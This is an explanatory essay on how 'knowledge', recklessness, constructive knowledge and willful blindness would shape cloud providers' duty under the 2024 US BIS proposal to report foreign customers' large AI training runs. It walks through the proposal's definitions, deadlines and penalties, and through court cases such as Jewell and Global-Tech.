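# Knowledge Standards and Willful Blindness in Cloud Provider Reporting Rules

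## What a reporting rule asks of a cloud provider

Some customers of cloud companies use rented computers to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a reporting rule requires the cloud company to tell the government about that training. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, proposed such a rule on 29 January 2024 in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal would have required a provider to report a foreign customer's training of certain large models whenever the provider had "knowledge" of it. "Knowledge" has several legal meanings. The narrowest covers only a company whose staff are aware of the training, while wider ones also cover a company that suspected it or would have noticed it by paying ordinary attention. The choice of meaning affects how many training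 runs the government learns about, because a company can to some extent choose what it finds out.

### The chain from chip to tenant

*Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines IaaS as a service that provides processing, storage or networks on which the customer can run "arbitrary software", including operating systems, without controlling the underlying hardware. A company that sells a finished program over the internet, such as an email service, knows what its computers are doing because it chose the program. By contrast, an IaaS customer chooses what to run on the rented machine, which could be a shop's website or a training run, the process by which an AI model learns from data on a set of chips. BIS used nearly the same definition in the 2024 proposal and extended it to free trials, virtual machines that share one physical computer,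 and "baremetal" servers that a single customer has to itself.

Several firms can be involved between the chip factory and the running model. A chip seller supplies the processors, often through a company that builds them into servers. A data center owner provides the building, power and cooling. The cloud provider sells time on the servers, and a reseller buys some of that time and sells it to others. The tenant is the customer whose work runs on the machines.

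Amazon, Google and Microsoft each fill several of these positions, while other companies fill only one. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, sells computing from 49 data centers and leases essentially all of them from other firms, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds* (2026). According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), BIS recognized in a January 2025 rule that one company may own the building, another guard it, another own the computing hardware and yet another use it. That rule has since been rescinded.

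Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, described a deal from early 2026 for a planned cluster of 500 server racks with 36,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $2.5 billion. Nvidia makes the chips, Aivres builds the servers, Aolani Cloud in Malaysia owns and operates the cluster, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is the tenant. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its compliance teams clear every cloud partner before the partner receives products. That check covers only the partner, which can sign up new tenants after the chips have arrived.

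The provider's contract may also name someone other than the tenant. Datasection, a Japanese cloud company, has more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for its Nvidia chips, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Wccftech. People familiar with the matter identified the customer as Tencent, another Chinese technology company, which dealt with Datasection through a third party.

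A reporting rule has to specify who reports. In its 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose cloud providers, including US resellers but not the foreign subsidiaries of US companies. A US provider would have had to collect reports from its foreign resellers and pass them on. The owner of the facility housing the machines would not have had to report. In one of BIS's examples, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's facility, and the US company files the report. BIS estimated that the rule would affect between about 25 and 1,837 firms. The top figure includes every US telecommunications reseller, most of which BIS did not expect the rule to affect.

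### Why governments turn to the provider

Officials have few ways to observe a training run directly because advanced AI development happens mostly inside private companies, so governments often depend on what those companies report about their own work. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) doubted that such reports are always reliable, since developers have growing reasons to obscure their results. Export controls did not close this gap. An export license creates a record when a chip crosses a border, but a customer in another country can use a chip remotely without anything being shipped. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that a company selling computing capacity was outside the export rules because it shipped nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. BIS departed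 from that advice for advanced AI chips only in November 2026.

Cloud providers are well placed to report on large training runs. When Heim and colleagues wrote, training the largest models took thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips in one place, and few companies own clusters of that size. Each typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator can learn about many developers from a few firms. Providers also already keep usage records for billing, allocating machines and checking that they deliver the service they promised. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider could use such records to tell a large training run from inference (running a finished model) and to estimate how much computing it used, without reading the customer's code or data. They compare this to older arrangements in which airlines check passengers' identities for the state and banks keep records and verify who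 their customers are.

BIS had a narrower concern, that foreign hackers could rent enough computing to train a model that would help automate their attacks. These hackers already rent American servers, abandon them and move to new ones before investigators can obtain records, and foreign resellers may not track who their customers are. The report BIS proposed would have disclosed at least who the foreign customer was and that the training run existed.

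### Events and states of mind as triggers

Every reporting duty needs a trigger, the condition that makes a report due. The trigger can be an objective event, such as a customer using more than a set amount of computing in a month or signing a contract for more than a set number of chips. Anyone with the usage records or the contract can check whether the event happened, regardless of what the provider believed. The trigger can also be the provider's state of mind, so that the duty starts when the provider knows of something, suspects it, or ought to have known. Two providers with identical customers may then have different reporting duties.

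Objective triggers suit facts that the provider measures itself, such as chip-hours. They fit badly when the provider depends on the customer for the facts, such as who ultimately owns the customer or whether a model will have the capabilities that worry the government. Punishing a provider for failing to report what a customer successfully hid seems harsh, and a knowledge trigger avoids that. But a knowledge trigger is harder to enforce, because officials must work out what the company knew from its employees, emails and records.

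A rule can also combine a knowledge standard with a numerical threshold. Under the interim final rule on remote access to chips that took effect on 19 November 2026 (the 2026 remote access rule), an exporter needs a license if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a data center that gives certain foreign companies, including Chinese ones, access to more than a fixed quantity of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips would exceed the limit. An exporter can calculate whether a given number of chips exceeds the limit, but its duty still depends on what it knows about the data center's customers.

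### The states of mind, in order

American lawyers often start from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. It has four mental states, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists from most to least blameworthy: purposely, knowingly, recklessly, and negligently. The drafters wanted legislatures to use these in place of older words with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously". Purpose matters little for a reporting trigger, since a provider can report a customer's training run without wanting it to happen. Two other ideas, willful blindness and liability with no mental element, matter a good deal.

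One hypothetical case can illustrate every item on the list. Suppose a rule requires US providers to report any foreign customer that trains a model above a certain size. A foreign laboratory rents 4,000 chips for eleven weeks and trains such a model, and the provider files no report. The versions of the case differ only in what happened inside the provider.

In the first version, the laboratory's engineers send the account manager the model's planned size and ask for help scheduling the run. The provider then has actual knowledge, meaning it is aware that the fact is true. Actual knowledge is often the hardest state to prove, because a company that puts nothing in writing leaves little evidence of what its staff understood.

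Suppose that nobody sends the specifications. The account manager reads in the press that the laboratory is about to train its next model on rented American chips, thinks this is almost certainly the account in question, and tells the support team to stay off the usage dashboard until the contract ends. This is willful blindness, which means suspecting that a fact is very likely true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. The law generally treats it as equal to knowledge, though courts have argued over the exact test. The *Model Penal Code* uses a slightly different test. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless that person actually believes that it does not exist, so an honest mistake is a defense even if it is unreasonable.

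Recklessness requires less suspicion than willful blindness and no deliberate avoidance of the truth. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. For example, a provider's compliance officer might put the chance that a laboratory is training a reportable model at about one in four, because similar laboratories sometimes do, and management might renew the contract without asking. The managers knew of the risk and went ahead, but they did not think such training was probable, so a rule that requires knowledge would most likely not cover them.

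Under a constructive knowledge standard, a provider can be treated as knowing something that no one there noticed. For example, if the invoices show 4,000 linked chips running almost without a break for eleven weeks, and a reasonable provider would have recognized a training run, the law attributes that knowledge to the company even if no one there thought about the laboratory. The closest Model Penal Code standard is negligence, which covers a person who "should be aware" of a serious risk and whose failure to see it is a gross departure from reasonable care. Rules usually signal constructive knowledge with phrases such as "should have known" or "reason to know", but these phrases do not always establish it. In the 2024 proposal, BIS listed "reason to know" as a variant of knowledge, yet defined knowledge by what a person is aware of.

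The lowest standard on the list is liability without any mental element. The provider is liable because the run took place and no report arrived, even if the laboratory hid behind a shell company with convincing forged papers and answered every sensible question with plausible lies. The *Model Penal Code* calls this "absolute liability" and reserves it mainly for minor violations and for offenses in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

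Under the Code, proof of a more culpable mental state also satisfies a requirement for a lesser one, so evidence that a provider knew meets a rule that requires only recklessness. Where a criminal statute names no mental state, recklessness is enough, so a drafter who writes "knows" sets a higher bar than the Code's default.

A mental state can also matter twice in a reporting rule, in the trigger and in the penalty. In the preamble to the 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected that intentional or knowing violations could bring criminal penalties and that unintentional violations would more likely bring civil penalties. A provider that knew about the laboratory's run and forgot to file would have met the knowledge trigger, but its failure to report would have been unintentional.

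### Reporting, inquiring and monitoring

A rule can impose three separate duties, which people often confuse. The first is to report what one knows. On its own, this duty covers only information that has already reached the provider, by whatever route. If the laboratory's engineers never mention the model and nobody looks, the provider has nothing to report.

A duty to inquire begins with a red flag, a circumstance suspicious enough that a firm must ask questions before going ahead. Suppose the laboratory had signed up as a small web-design business, then asked for 4,000 chips in one connected block and declined to explain why. The provider would have to find out more before granting access, and if the answers revealed a reportable run, it would have to report the run. BIS used the idea in a May 2025 policy statement, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance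 Guidance* (2025) summarizes. Under that statement, supplying advanced chips or related services to a cloud provider that will train models for companies from China or another country under a US arms embargo is a red flag, because the models might serve weapons programs or military intelligence.

A duty to monitor requires a provider to look for certain facts whether or not anything suspicious has appeared. The provider might have to check every large account each week, including the laboratory's and those of a hundred film studios and drug companies that have done nothing wrong. This is the most expensive of the three duties and the most intrusive for customers. The 2024 proposal contained something close to it, but only as an option. A provider that set up a program to detect signs of malicious cyber activity in its accounts could ask BIS to excuse it from the proposal's identity-checking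 requirements.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks and record keeping are both distinct from monitoring. KYC checks establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. A provider can complete them fully when the account opens and still not learn what the customer later runs. Its systems may also log a customer's usage to the minute while no employee reads the log. Heim and colleagues treat record keeping and verification (actively checking identities and activities) as separate from reporting. In many cases they would have providers keep the information and release it only when existing law, such as a warrant, requires it, though they accept that regulators may want providers to report a large training run unprompted.

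If a rule requires providers to report only what they know and doesn't require them to monitor, a provider can benefit from not knowing. Suppose two providers rent computing power to the same foreign laboratory. One runs software that recognizes training workloads, so it learns of the training run and faces a penalty if it doesn't report it. The other never bought the software, and its sales staff ask customers only about chips and dates, so it has no duty to report. The government hears only from the provider that looked, and companies that want to avoid paperwork and legal exposure have a reason to stop looking. Treating willful blindness as knowledge covers a manager who suspected a particular run and kept staff from checking the dashboard. It does much less about a company that organized its business years earlier so that nobody there would suspect anything.

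## The knowledge trigger in the 2024 US proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its January 2024 proposal to carry out two executive orders. BIS made a provider's duty to report depend on what the provider knew, a condition that neither order contained.

### From an event to a state of mind

President Trump signed the first order, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, and it did not address AI training. Commerce asked for early comments that September and received 21. It had not yet proposed a rule when President Biden signed Order 14110, a broad order on AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(c) of that order told Commerce to require a report whenever "a foreign person transacts" with a US provider to train a large AI model that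 could be used in cyberattacks. Three months later, BIS combined the identity checks and the training reports in one proposal.

Order 14110 called for a report whenever a foreign customer made a deal "to train" a model. BIS narrowed this trigger by requiring a report only from a provider with "knowledge" of the deal. It also widened the trigger to cover any deal that "could result" in training, whatever the customer intended.

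### Three phrases with one meaning

The definitions are in proposed section 7.301 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), the official collection of US agency rules. The one-line entry for knowledge uses the definition in 15 CFR 772.1, part of the main US export rules. BIS gave that definition's wording in the preamble, the explanation printed before the rule's text.

Under that wording, a provider knows of a circumstance if it has "positive knowledge" that the circumstance exists or is "substantially certain to occur", which extends actual knowledge to nearly certain future events. It also knows of a circumstance if it has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS said officials would infer this awareness from "the conscious disregard of facts known to a person" and from a person's "willful avoidance of facts".

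Under the *Model Penal Code*, consciously disregarding a substantial risk is enough for recklessness. In BIS's definition of knowledge, disregarding known facts is only evidence that a person was aware of a high probability. BIS gave no figure for "high", but a compliance officer who put the chance of a reportable training run at one in four would probably fall outside the definition.

The definition also lists "know", "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of the same term. They therefore mean the same thing, although a reader would naturally expect "know" to be the hardest to prove and "reason to believe" the easiest. A provider has "reason to believe" that a customer is training a model only if it is sure of this or aware that it is highly probable. Writing "reason to know" would not by itself have let BIS reach a provider whose invoices showed an obvious training run that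 nobody noticed, because the definition still required awareness.

Several readers understood it differently. Mondaq's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) listed the three phrases separately, as if each added something to the duty. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud, web-hosting and domain-name companies, told Commerce that the proposal covered actual and constructive knowledge. It cited the passage on high probability, which refers only to awareness.

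BIS had given the Coalition some grounds for this reading in the preamble's discussion of enforcement, where it described a violation as failing to report a transaction that a provider "knows or should know" about. "Should know" signals constructive knowledge, and it appears in neither the definition nor the proposed section on penalties. If BIS had finalized both passages, a provider that had noticed nothing could have relied on the rule, while officials could have relied on the preamble. The provider would have had the better argument, because a preamble explains a regulation but is not part of it.

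### What counts as a covered transaction

A provider had to report a "covered transaction" when it had knowledge of one. Proposed section 7.308 defined this as a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could result in the training of a large AI model" that could be misused in cyberattacks. The definition also covered a deal that met it only after the arrangements changed. A "transaction" was any transfer of value, "whether proposed or completed", including an investment or a merger. Read literally, the definition could cover a price quotation for a large cluster before anyone had signed a contract.

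BIS gave four examples:

- A foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's machines, and the model's specifications meet the technical conditions.
- A US company invests in a foreign company and provides part of the money as credits for its own computing. It has "reason to believe" that the foreign company intends to spend the credits on training such a model.
- A US company agrees to train a model for a foreign client, and the planned model falls short of the conditions. After training starts, changes in the procedure or new insights into the model's capabilities give the US company "reason to believe" that it will meet them after all. The transaction becomes covered at that point.
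- A US company trains a qualifying model for a foreign client in someone else's facility and has to report it.

The defined meaning of "knowledge" also applies in the second and third examples. The investor must at least be aware of a high probability that its partner will spend the credits on a qualifying model. Knowing only that the partner is an ambitious AI company would not be enough.

The third example makes it unclear whether belief is part of what makes a transaction covered or matters only to the duty to report it. Section 7.308 makes knowledge the trigger for a report, then defines a covered transaction by its possible results, without mentioning anyone's state of mind. Yet in the example the transaction *becomes* covered when the US company forms a belief about it. If belief is part of the definition, a transaction that nobody suspects is outside the rule. If belief matters only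 to the reporting duty, a transaction can be covered without anyone noticing, which affects the filing deadline.

In every example, the US company also has the specifications, holds a stake in the customer or runs the training itself. BIS gave no example of a foreign tenant that rents 4,000 chips, loads its own software and tells the provider nothing. That is an ordinary way to use IaaS, and it is the case where a provider would most need guidance on what counts as knowledge.

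### High probability of a possibility

To decide whether to report a deal, a provider had to ask whether it was aware of a high probability that the deal *could* result in training a model with *potential* capabilities that *could* be used maliciously.

Suppose a foreign film studio rents 4,000 chips to render animation, and the account manager thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the studio will train a large model. The manager is not aware of a high probability of training, but may be almost certain that the deal *could* result in training, since the chips are suitable and the studio can run whatever it likes. On a literal reading, the provider knows of a covered transaction, as it would with nearly every foreign customer that rents enough chips. The knowledge requirement would exclude hardly anyone, and the reporting duty would depend mainly on the size of the rental.

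A narrower reading requires a realistic prospect of training, judged from the terms of the deal and what the provider knows of the customer's plans. This reading fits the examples better and is closer to Order 14110's phrase about transacting "to train" a model. BIS's wording permits both readings, but the word "knowledge" would seem to have no effect under the broader one. Even so, a provider facing penalties for a missing report might not want to rely on the narrower reading.

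A test based on possible misuse excludes few models. BIS's list of malicious uses included social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), finding software vulnerabilities and spreading disinformation, and a model qualified even if it could aid only "aspects" of such activity. Almost any capable language model can help write a deceptive email. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could capture all sufficiently large models.

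### A model definition still to be written

BIS planned to publish technical conditions later to settle which models counted, and the proposed text contained only a description. A covered model had to meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have "technical parameters of concern", and also have capabilities useful in cyberattacks. The first term came from Order 14110 and meant a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk or that someone could easily modify to do so. A provider could not apply the performance test when it signed a contract, because nobody can measure a model's performance before the model exists. BIS never defined "technical parameters of concern".

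The Commerce Department would instead have published the conditions as "interpretive rules" in the Federal Register and updated them as technology changed. BIS suggested that one condition might be the amount of computing used in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Order 14110 set interim conditions, to apply until Commerce chose its own, of more than 10²⁶ computing operations on a large and closely linked cluster. BIS referred to these conditions in one of its questions to the public but did not include the number in the rule.

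A numerical threshold would have made much of the uncertainty manageable, because providers could have checked whether a rental "could result" in a covered model. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If 4,000 of them ran without a break for eleven weeks, they would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter of the stopgap threshold. A provider could calculate this from the contract alone and conclude that the rental could not result in a covered model, unless the customer was combining it with computing from elsewhere.

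The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made the missing conditions its main objection to the reporting duty. It argued that the proposal did not substantively define a covered transaction, because any AI model in the wrong hands could help with something malicious, even if it only generated phone numbers to dial. Providers would therefore have to treat every foreign customer's use of any AI model as reportable. The coalition goes too far with the phone-number example, which relies on the capabilities half of the definition and leaves out the half about technical conditions. Such a small program could qualify only through the undefined "parameters of concern". The objection is sound for larger models, because no provider can be aware of a high probability that a model meets unpublished conditions.

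The Coalition also objected to the procedure. Agencies can issue interpretive rules without first inviting public comment because such rules are meant only to explain existing duties. BIS called its planned determination, which would have set which training runs providers had to report, "binding". The Coalition argued that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, requires public comment on a standard with that effect. It asked Commerce to hold back the AI provisions until the conditions were ready for comment.

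### Fifteen days from what

A US provider had 15 calendar days to file. Under the BIS proposal, the period began when the covered transaction occurred "or" when the provider or reseller had "knowledge" that it had occurred.

Suppose a foreign laboratory signs a rental contract on 1 March and the provider first learns about the planned model on 1 May. The report was due on 16 March if the deadline runs from the transaction, before the provider knew anything, or on 16 May if it runs from the provider's knowledge. The later date is more sensible, because the provider had no duty to report until it knew. The conflict disappears if, as the third example suggests, a deal becomes covered only once the provider has reason to believe it qualifies. But BIS could have avoided the question by naming only one starting point.

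The drafting problem is worse for foreign resellers. A US provider had to require its foreign resellers to report to it within 15 days, with the same two starting points. The provider then had to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days "of the covered transaction", and BIS did not let this period start from the date of knowledge instead. If a reseller in Malaysia learned 40 days after the covered transaction that its customer was training a covered model, it could report to the US provider as late as day 55, but the provider's own deadline would have passed on day 30. This looks like a drafting mistake, but as written it would have put providers in breach over reports they had not yet received.

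A provider's other duties toward resellers depended less on its state of mind. It could not sell to a foreign reseller unless it made "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that the reseller complied with the reporting rules. If it received evidence or discovered facts indicating that a reseller had not complied, it had to notify the reseller and ask for written confirmation that the reseller was complying or had fixed the problem. If further evidence showed that the problem remained, it had to suspend service until the reseller gave adequate assurances. Officials could enforce these duties by showing what evidence had reached the provider, without proving what anyone there concluded from it.

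### What the report had to contain

The proposed Section 7.308 called for much more information than the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, although the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in the preamble that filing a report would take 20 minutes on average.

The first part of the report covered the customer, including legal names, addresses, the ultimate beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer), payment details, contact information, and the IP addresses used to access the account, with dates and times. Providers would already have collected most of this under the proposal's identity checks.

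The second part covered the training run: the estimated number of computing operations, the expected start and finish dates, and information on training practices, including the kind of AI chip. BIS also asked how the trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, would be stored and protected. The provider had to list any security incident from the previous four years that had led to unauthorized access to model weights or source code. A provider knows which chips it rents out and can estimate the operations, but it will rarely know about a customer's past break-ins unless the customer volunteers the information.

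Each filer had to certify that the report was "true, correct, and complete". A provider could therefore have to report because it was aware of a high probability that a transaction was reportable, and then have to certify details it did not have. In practice it would have to ask the customer, who would then learn that a report was going to the US government. The proposal did not forbid this. A provider had 15 days to correct an error after gaining "knowledge" of it, and 15 days to answer any BIS request for further information.

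### Did providers have to look?

No clause in the proposal required a provider to monitor what its customers ran. The closest provision was section 7.304, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. It required each provider to send Commerce a certification form describing its customer identification program, the written procedures for checking who its customers were. The form had to include the provider's procedures for identifying when a foreign person was transacting to train a covered model, and the tools it used to detect such training runs.

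The duty to describe detection procedures does not appear to imply a duty to have any. Section 7.302 lists what a customer identification program must contain, such as identity verification, record keeping and periodic review, but does not include detecting training runs. BIS also set no minimum standard for detection and no penalty for having no tools, so a provider could apparently have written "none" on the form.

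That answer might still have had consequences. Commerce could assess a provider's compliance at its own discretion, considering, among other factors, whether foreign customers were likely to use the provider's services to train covered models. It could then recommend measures to reduce that risk, and failure to adopt them counted against the provider in the next assessment. Although the text describes the measures as recommendations, officials could have used this process to press large providers, one at a time, into monitoring.

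Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) summarized the proposal as imposing "monitoring" obligations along with identity checks and reporting. The proposal did include monitoring, but for purposes other than detecting training runs. A provider that failed to verify a customer's identity could put the account under enhanced monitoring, and providers had to act on evidence that their foreign resellers were breaking the rules. The optional abuse-detection program, which could exempt a provider from the identity checks, concerned hacking. An exempt provider still had to report training it knew about (section 7.308) but no longer had to describe how it detected training runs (section 7.304).

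Red flags, which elsewhere in US law can oblige a firm to ask questions, would not have helped much either. BIS defined a "Red Flag" as a pattern or activity that indicates "the possible existence of malicious cyber-enabled activities", meaning attempts to compromise or impair computer systems or the information on them. A sudden order for thousands of linked chips was not a red flag under this definition, because training a model is not an attack on a computer, even if the model might later be used in one. BIS seems to have noticed this gap, since it asked the public which red flags, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign person was training a covered model. To adopt any, it would have had to change its definition or write a separate one for training.

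The Coalition added that providers cannot see customers' workloads, and it proposed letting them rely on customers' own statements about their models. The quality of the reports would then depend on the customers with the most reason to conceal their work.

### Penalties

Section 7.309 prohibited failing to submit a required report, and the penalties came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For a large cloud contract, twice the transaction value would be the greater amount. For example, renting 4,000 chips for eleven weeks at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour costs about $15 million, so the maximum penalty would be about $30 million.

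Someone who violated the rule could face a civil penalty regardless of their state of mind. A provider that knew about a training run but forgot to file could therefore have to pay. BIS did require knowledge for third parties, who were liable if they "knowingly" caused a violation.

The criminal penalty for a person who acted "willfully" was a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. In US criminal law, "willfully" usually means that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. An account manager who knew about the laboratory's model but had never heard of the reporting rule might therefore have acted knowingly without acting willfully. The text of the rule would have taken precedence over the preamble's looser phrase, "intentionally or knowingly".

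Any false or misleading statement to Commerce about compliance was a separate violation, even if the speaker did not know it was false. BIS also reminded filers that knowingly and willfully lying to the government can bring five years in prison under another statute. Together with the certification, this meant that a provider unsure of its facts risked failing to report something it "knew" if it stayed silent, and certifying something untrue if it filed.

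BIS also invited anyone who learned of a likely violation to notify the agency. Such tips could matter under a knowledge standard, because an employee who had warned a manager about an account would be a witness to what the company knew.

### After the revocation of Order 14110

Comments closed on 29 April 2024. Many objections concerned the identity checks more than the training reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) recommended that the government revise or rescind Order 13984 itself, arguing that such checks are costly and do little to reduce abuse. BIS had issued no final rule by January 2025, when President Trump returned to office and revoked Order 14110.

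The revocation of Order 14110 did not automatically cancel the proposal, but it removed most of the reason for section 7.308, the training-report requirement. Order 13984, from Trump's first term, supports the identity checks, and BIS's website describes it as directing Commerce to propose "know your customer" requirements for cloud services. Only Order 14110 told Commerce to require training reports. However, BIS cited IEEPA, the National Emergencies Act, Order 13984 and an earlier order on technology supply chains as legal authorities for the rule, but not Order 14110. A later administration could try to revive the training reports under those authorities, though it would have to explain how powers aimed at foreign hackers extend to the training of a model that nobody has yet used in an attack.

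AGORA still listed the proposal as neither enacted nor finalized when it collected the text in March 2025. By December 2026 BIS appears to have published neither a final rule nor a notice of withdrawal, so the proposal is formally still pending and has no legal force. The remote access rule of November 2026 did not adopt it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), that rule amended the export regulations and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The proposal's Section 7.308 would be in a different part of the Commerce Department's rules. No provider has had to file a report under it, so no court has had to decide what a provider must be aware of before it "knows" that a customer is training a model.

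## When avoiding a fact counts as knowing it

No court has interpreted the 2024 proposal, but American judges have argued for decades about its central phrase, an awareness of "a high probability" that something is true. The early cases mostly concerned people who carried drugs or handled stolen goods without asking questions. Later cases involved websites and internet companies, which are more like cloud providers because they serve many customers and see only part of what each one does.

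### The secret compartment

A stranger who called himself Ray offered to sell marijuana to a man named Jewell and a friend in a Tijuana bar. When they declined, he offered them $100 to drive a car across the border into the United States. The friend refused because the job "didn't sound right". Jewell accepted. He checked the glove box, under the front seat and the trunk, where he noticed a gap he could not explain, and drove on without looking further. Customs agents found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the back seat. According to a drug enforcement agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car.

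At trial, Jewell testified that he had not known about the marijuana. The judge told the jurors that they could convict him anyway if his ignorance came "solely and entirely" from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth, and they convicted him. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people commonly "know" things they are not absolutely certain of. It also worried that if only certainty counted, smugglers would take care not to look, and a jury that believed a courier's claim of ignorance would have to acquit.

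The majority relied on the high-probability test in section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, which has an exception for honest belief. That section covers only existing facts, so it fits a training run already under way better than one that a tenant might start next month. BIS's definition, by contrast, expressly covers a "future occurrence" too.

Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote for the four dissenters. He accepted the Code's definition but thought the trial judge's instruction had left out its safeguards, which are the requirement of high probability and the exception for honest belief. His example was a child in Mexico whose mother gives him a wrapped present, which he decides to take home without learning what is inside. The child deliberately avoids knowing, but he is innocent unless he is aware that the package very probably contains drugs. The majority agreed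 that a better instruction would have mentioned both safeguards, but thought the judge's words implied them.

Rollin Perkins, a criminal law scholar whom Kennedy cited, made the opposite complaint about the Code: it does not reach someone who is warned and deliberately avoids learning more before forming any belief. That gap could matter for companies, where a warning may arrive in an inbox without anyone thinking about it long enough to form a belief.

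### The copied deep fryer

The U.S. Supreme Court set out its own test for willful blindness in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply fryers to an American brand, so it bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's product. The lawyer missed the patent and wrote a letter clearing the design. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing its American customers to infringe, a claim that requires Pentalpha to have known that their sales infringed a patent.

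The lower appeals court had ruled against Pentalpha because the company deliberately disregarded a known risk that SEB had a patent. Eight justices found that standard too loose, since it required neither a strong belief nor any effort to stay ignorant, but they still ruled against Pentalpha. Under their test, a defendant is willfully blind only if they subjectively believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

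As evidence that Pentalpha believed SEB's fryer was probably patented, the justices cited the company's market research, the fryer's growing sales, and the decision to copy its technology so closely. As evidence that Pentalpha avoided finding out, they cited the conduct of its president, John Sham, an inventor with many US patents. Pentalpha copied a fryer made for a foreign market, and Sham knew that such products usually carry no US patent markings. He also didn't tell the lawyer doing the patent search about the copying, and the justices could think of no reason for this except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability". When asked whether the lawyer would have done better with that information, Sham replied only that a patent search is not an easy job.

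Pentalpha would have escaped liability if the facts had been slightly different. Suppose Sham had thought there was a one-in-four chance of a patent, told the lawyer everything and sold the fryers anyway. He would have been reckless at most, because he would have knowingly taken a risk but neither thought a patent highly probable nor avoided finding out. If he had never thought about patents, although a careful manufacturer would have, he would have been negligent. Similarly, a driver in Jewell's position who thought drugs were merely possible would have been reckless, and one who failed to notice the gap in the trunk would have been negligent at most. Prosecutors had proposed a negligence theory at Jewell's trial, and the judge rejected it.

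The Supreme Court's test is stricter than the Code's in that it requires the person to have acted to avoid the truth. Under the Code, awareness of a high probability is enough. BIS followed the Code, treating "willful avoidance of facts" as evidence of awareness and not as a separate requirement. A manager who is almost sure that a tenant is training a reportable model, and who neither investigates nor avoids finding out, would have knowledge under BIS's definition but might not be willfully blind under *Global-Tech*.

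The fryer case was a civil lawsuit, so the doctrine is no longer confined to criminal trials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), it was also the first case in which the Supreme Court let willful blindness substitute for actual knowledge, and the ruling could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

### Failing to look and taking care not to look

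Courts disagree most about people who never asked. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990), a gambler named Janis rented a house near Chicago to members of a gambling ring, who used it to take bets by telephone. The house was a short way down a side street off the road Janis drove to work, and prosecutors argued that he could easily have driven past to see what was going on. The judges thought that was irrelevant, because Janis "failed to display curiosity" but did nothing to avoid learning the truth. He would have been willfully blind if the house had been on his route and he had changed his commute to avoid seeing it. The court ordered a new trial.

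The same judges accepted that avoidance can be purely mental, as when someone cuts off their normal curiosity "by an effort of will". Outsiders can hardly tell this from an ordinary lack of curiosity, as later Seventh Circuit cases show. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2002) reported on two gun sellers who claimed to suspect nothing and asked nothing, even when circumstances suggested that customers were buying guns for other people. One testified that he would ask no follow-up questions as long as a licensed buyer said he was buying the guns for himself. The court held that their failure to act justified an "ostrich instruction", the judges' nickname for telling jurors about willful blindness. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2012) reported a similar ruling against a woman who had worked on a fraudulent scheme and said she only followed orders. Yet the same court reversed the conviction of Macias,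 who had carried money for a cocaine ring, because he had no independent duty to investigate where the money came from.

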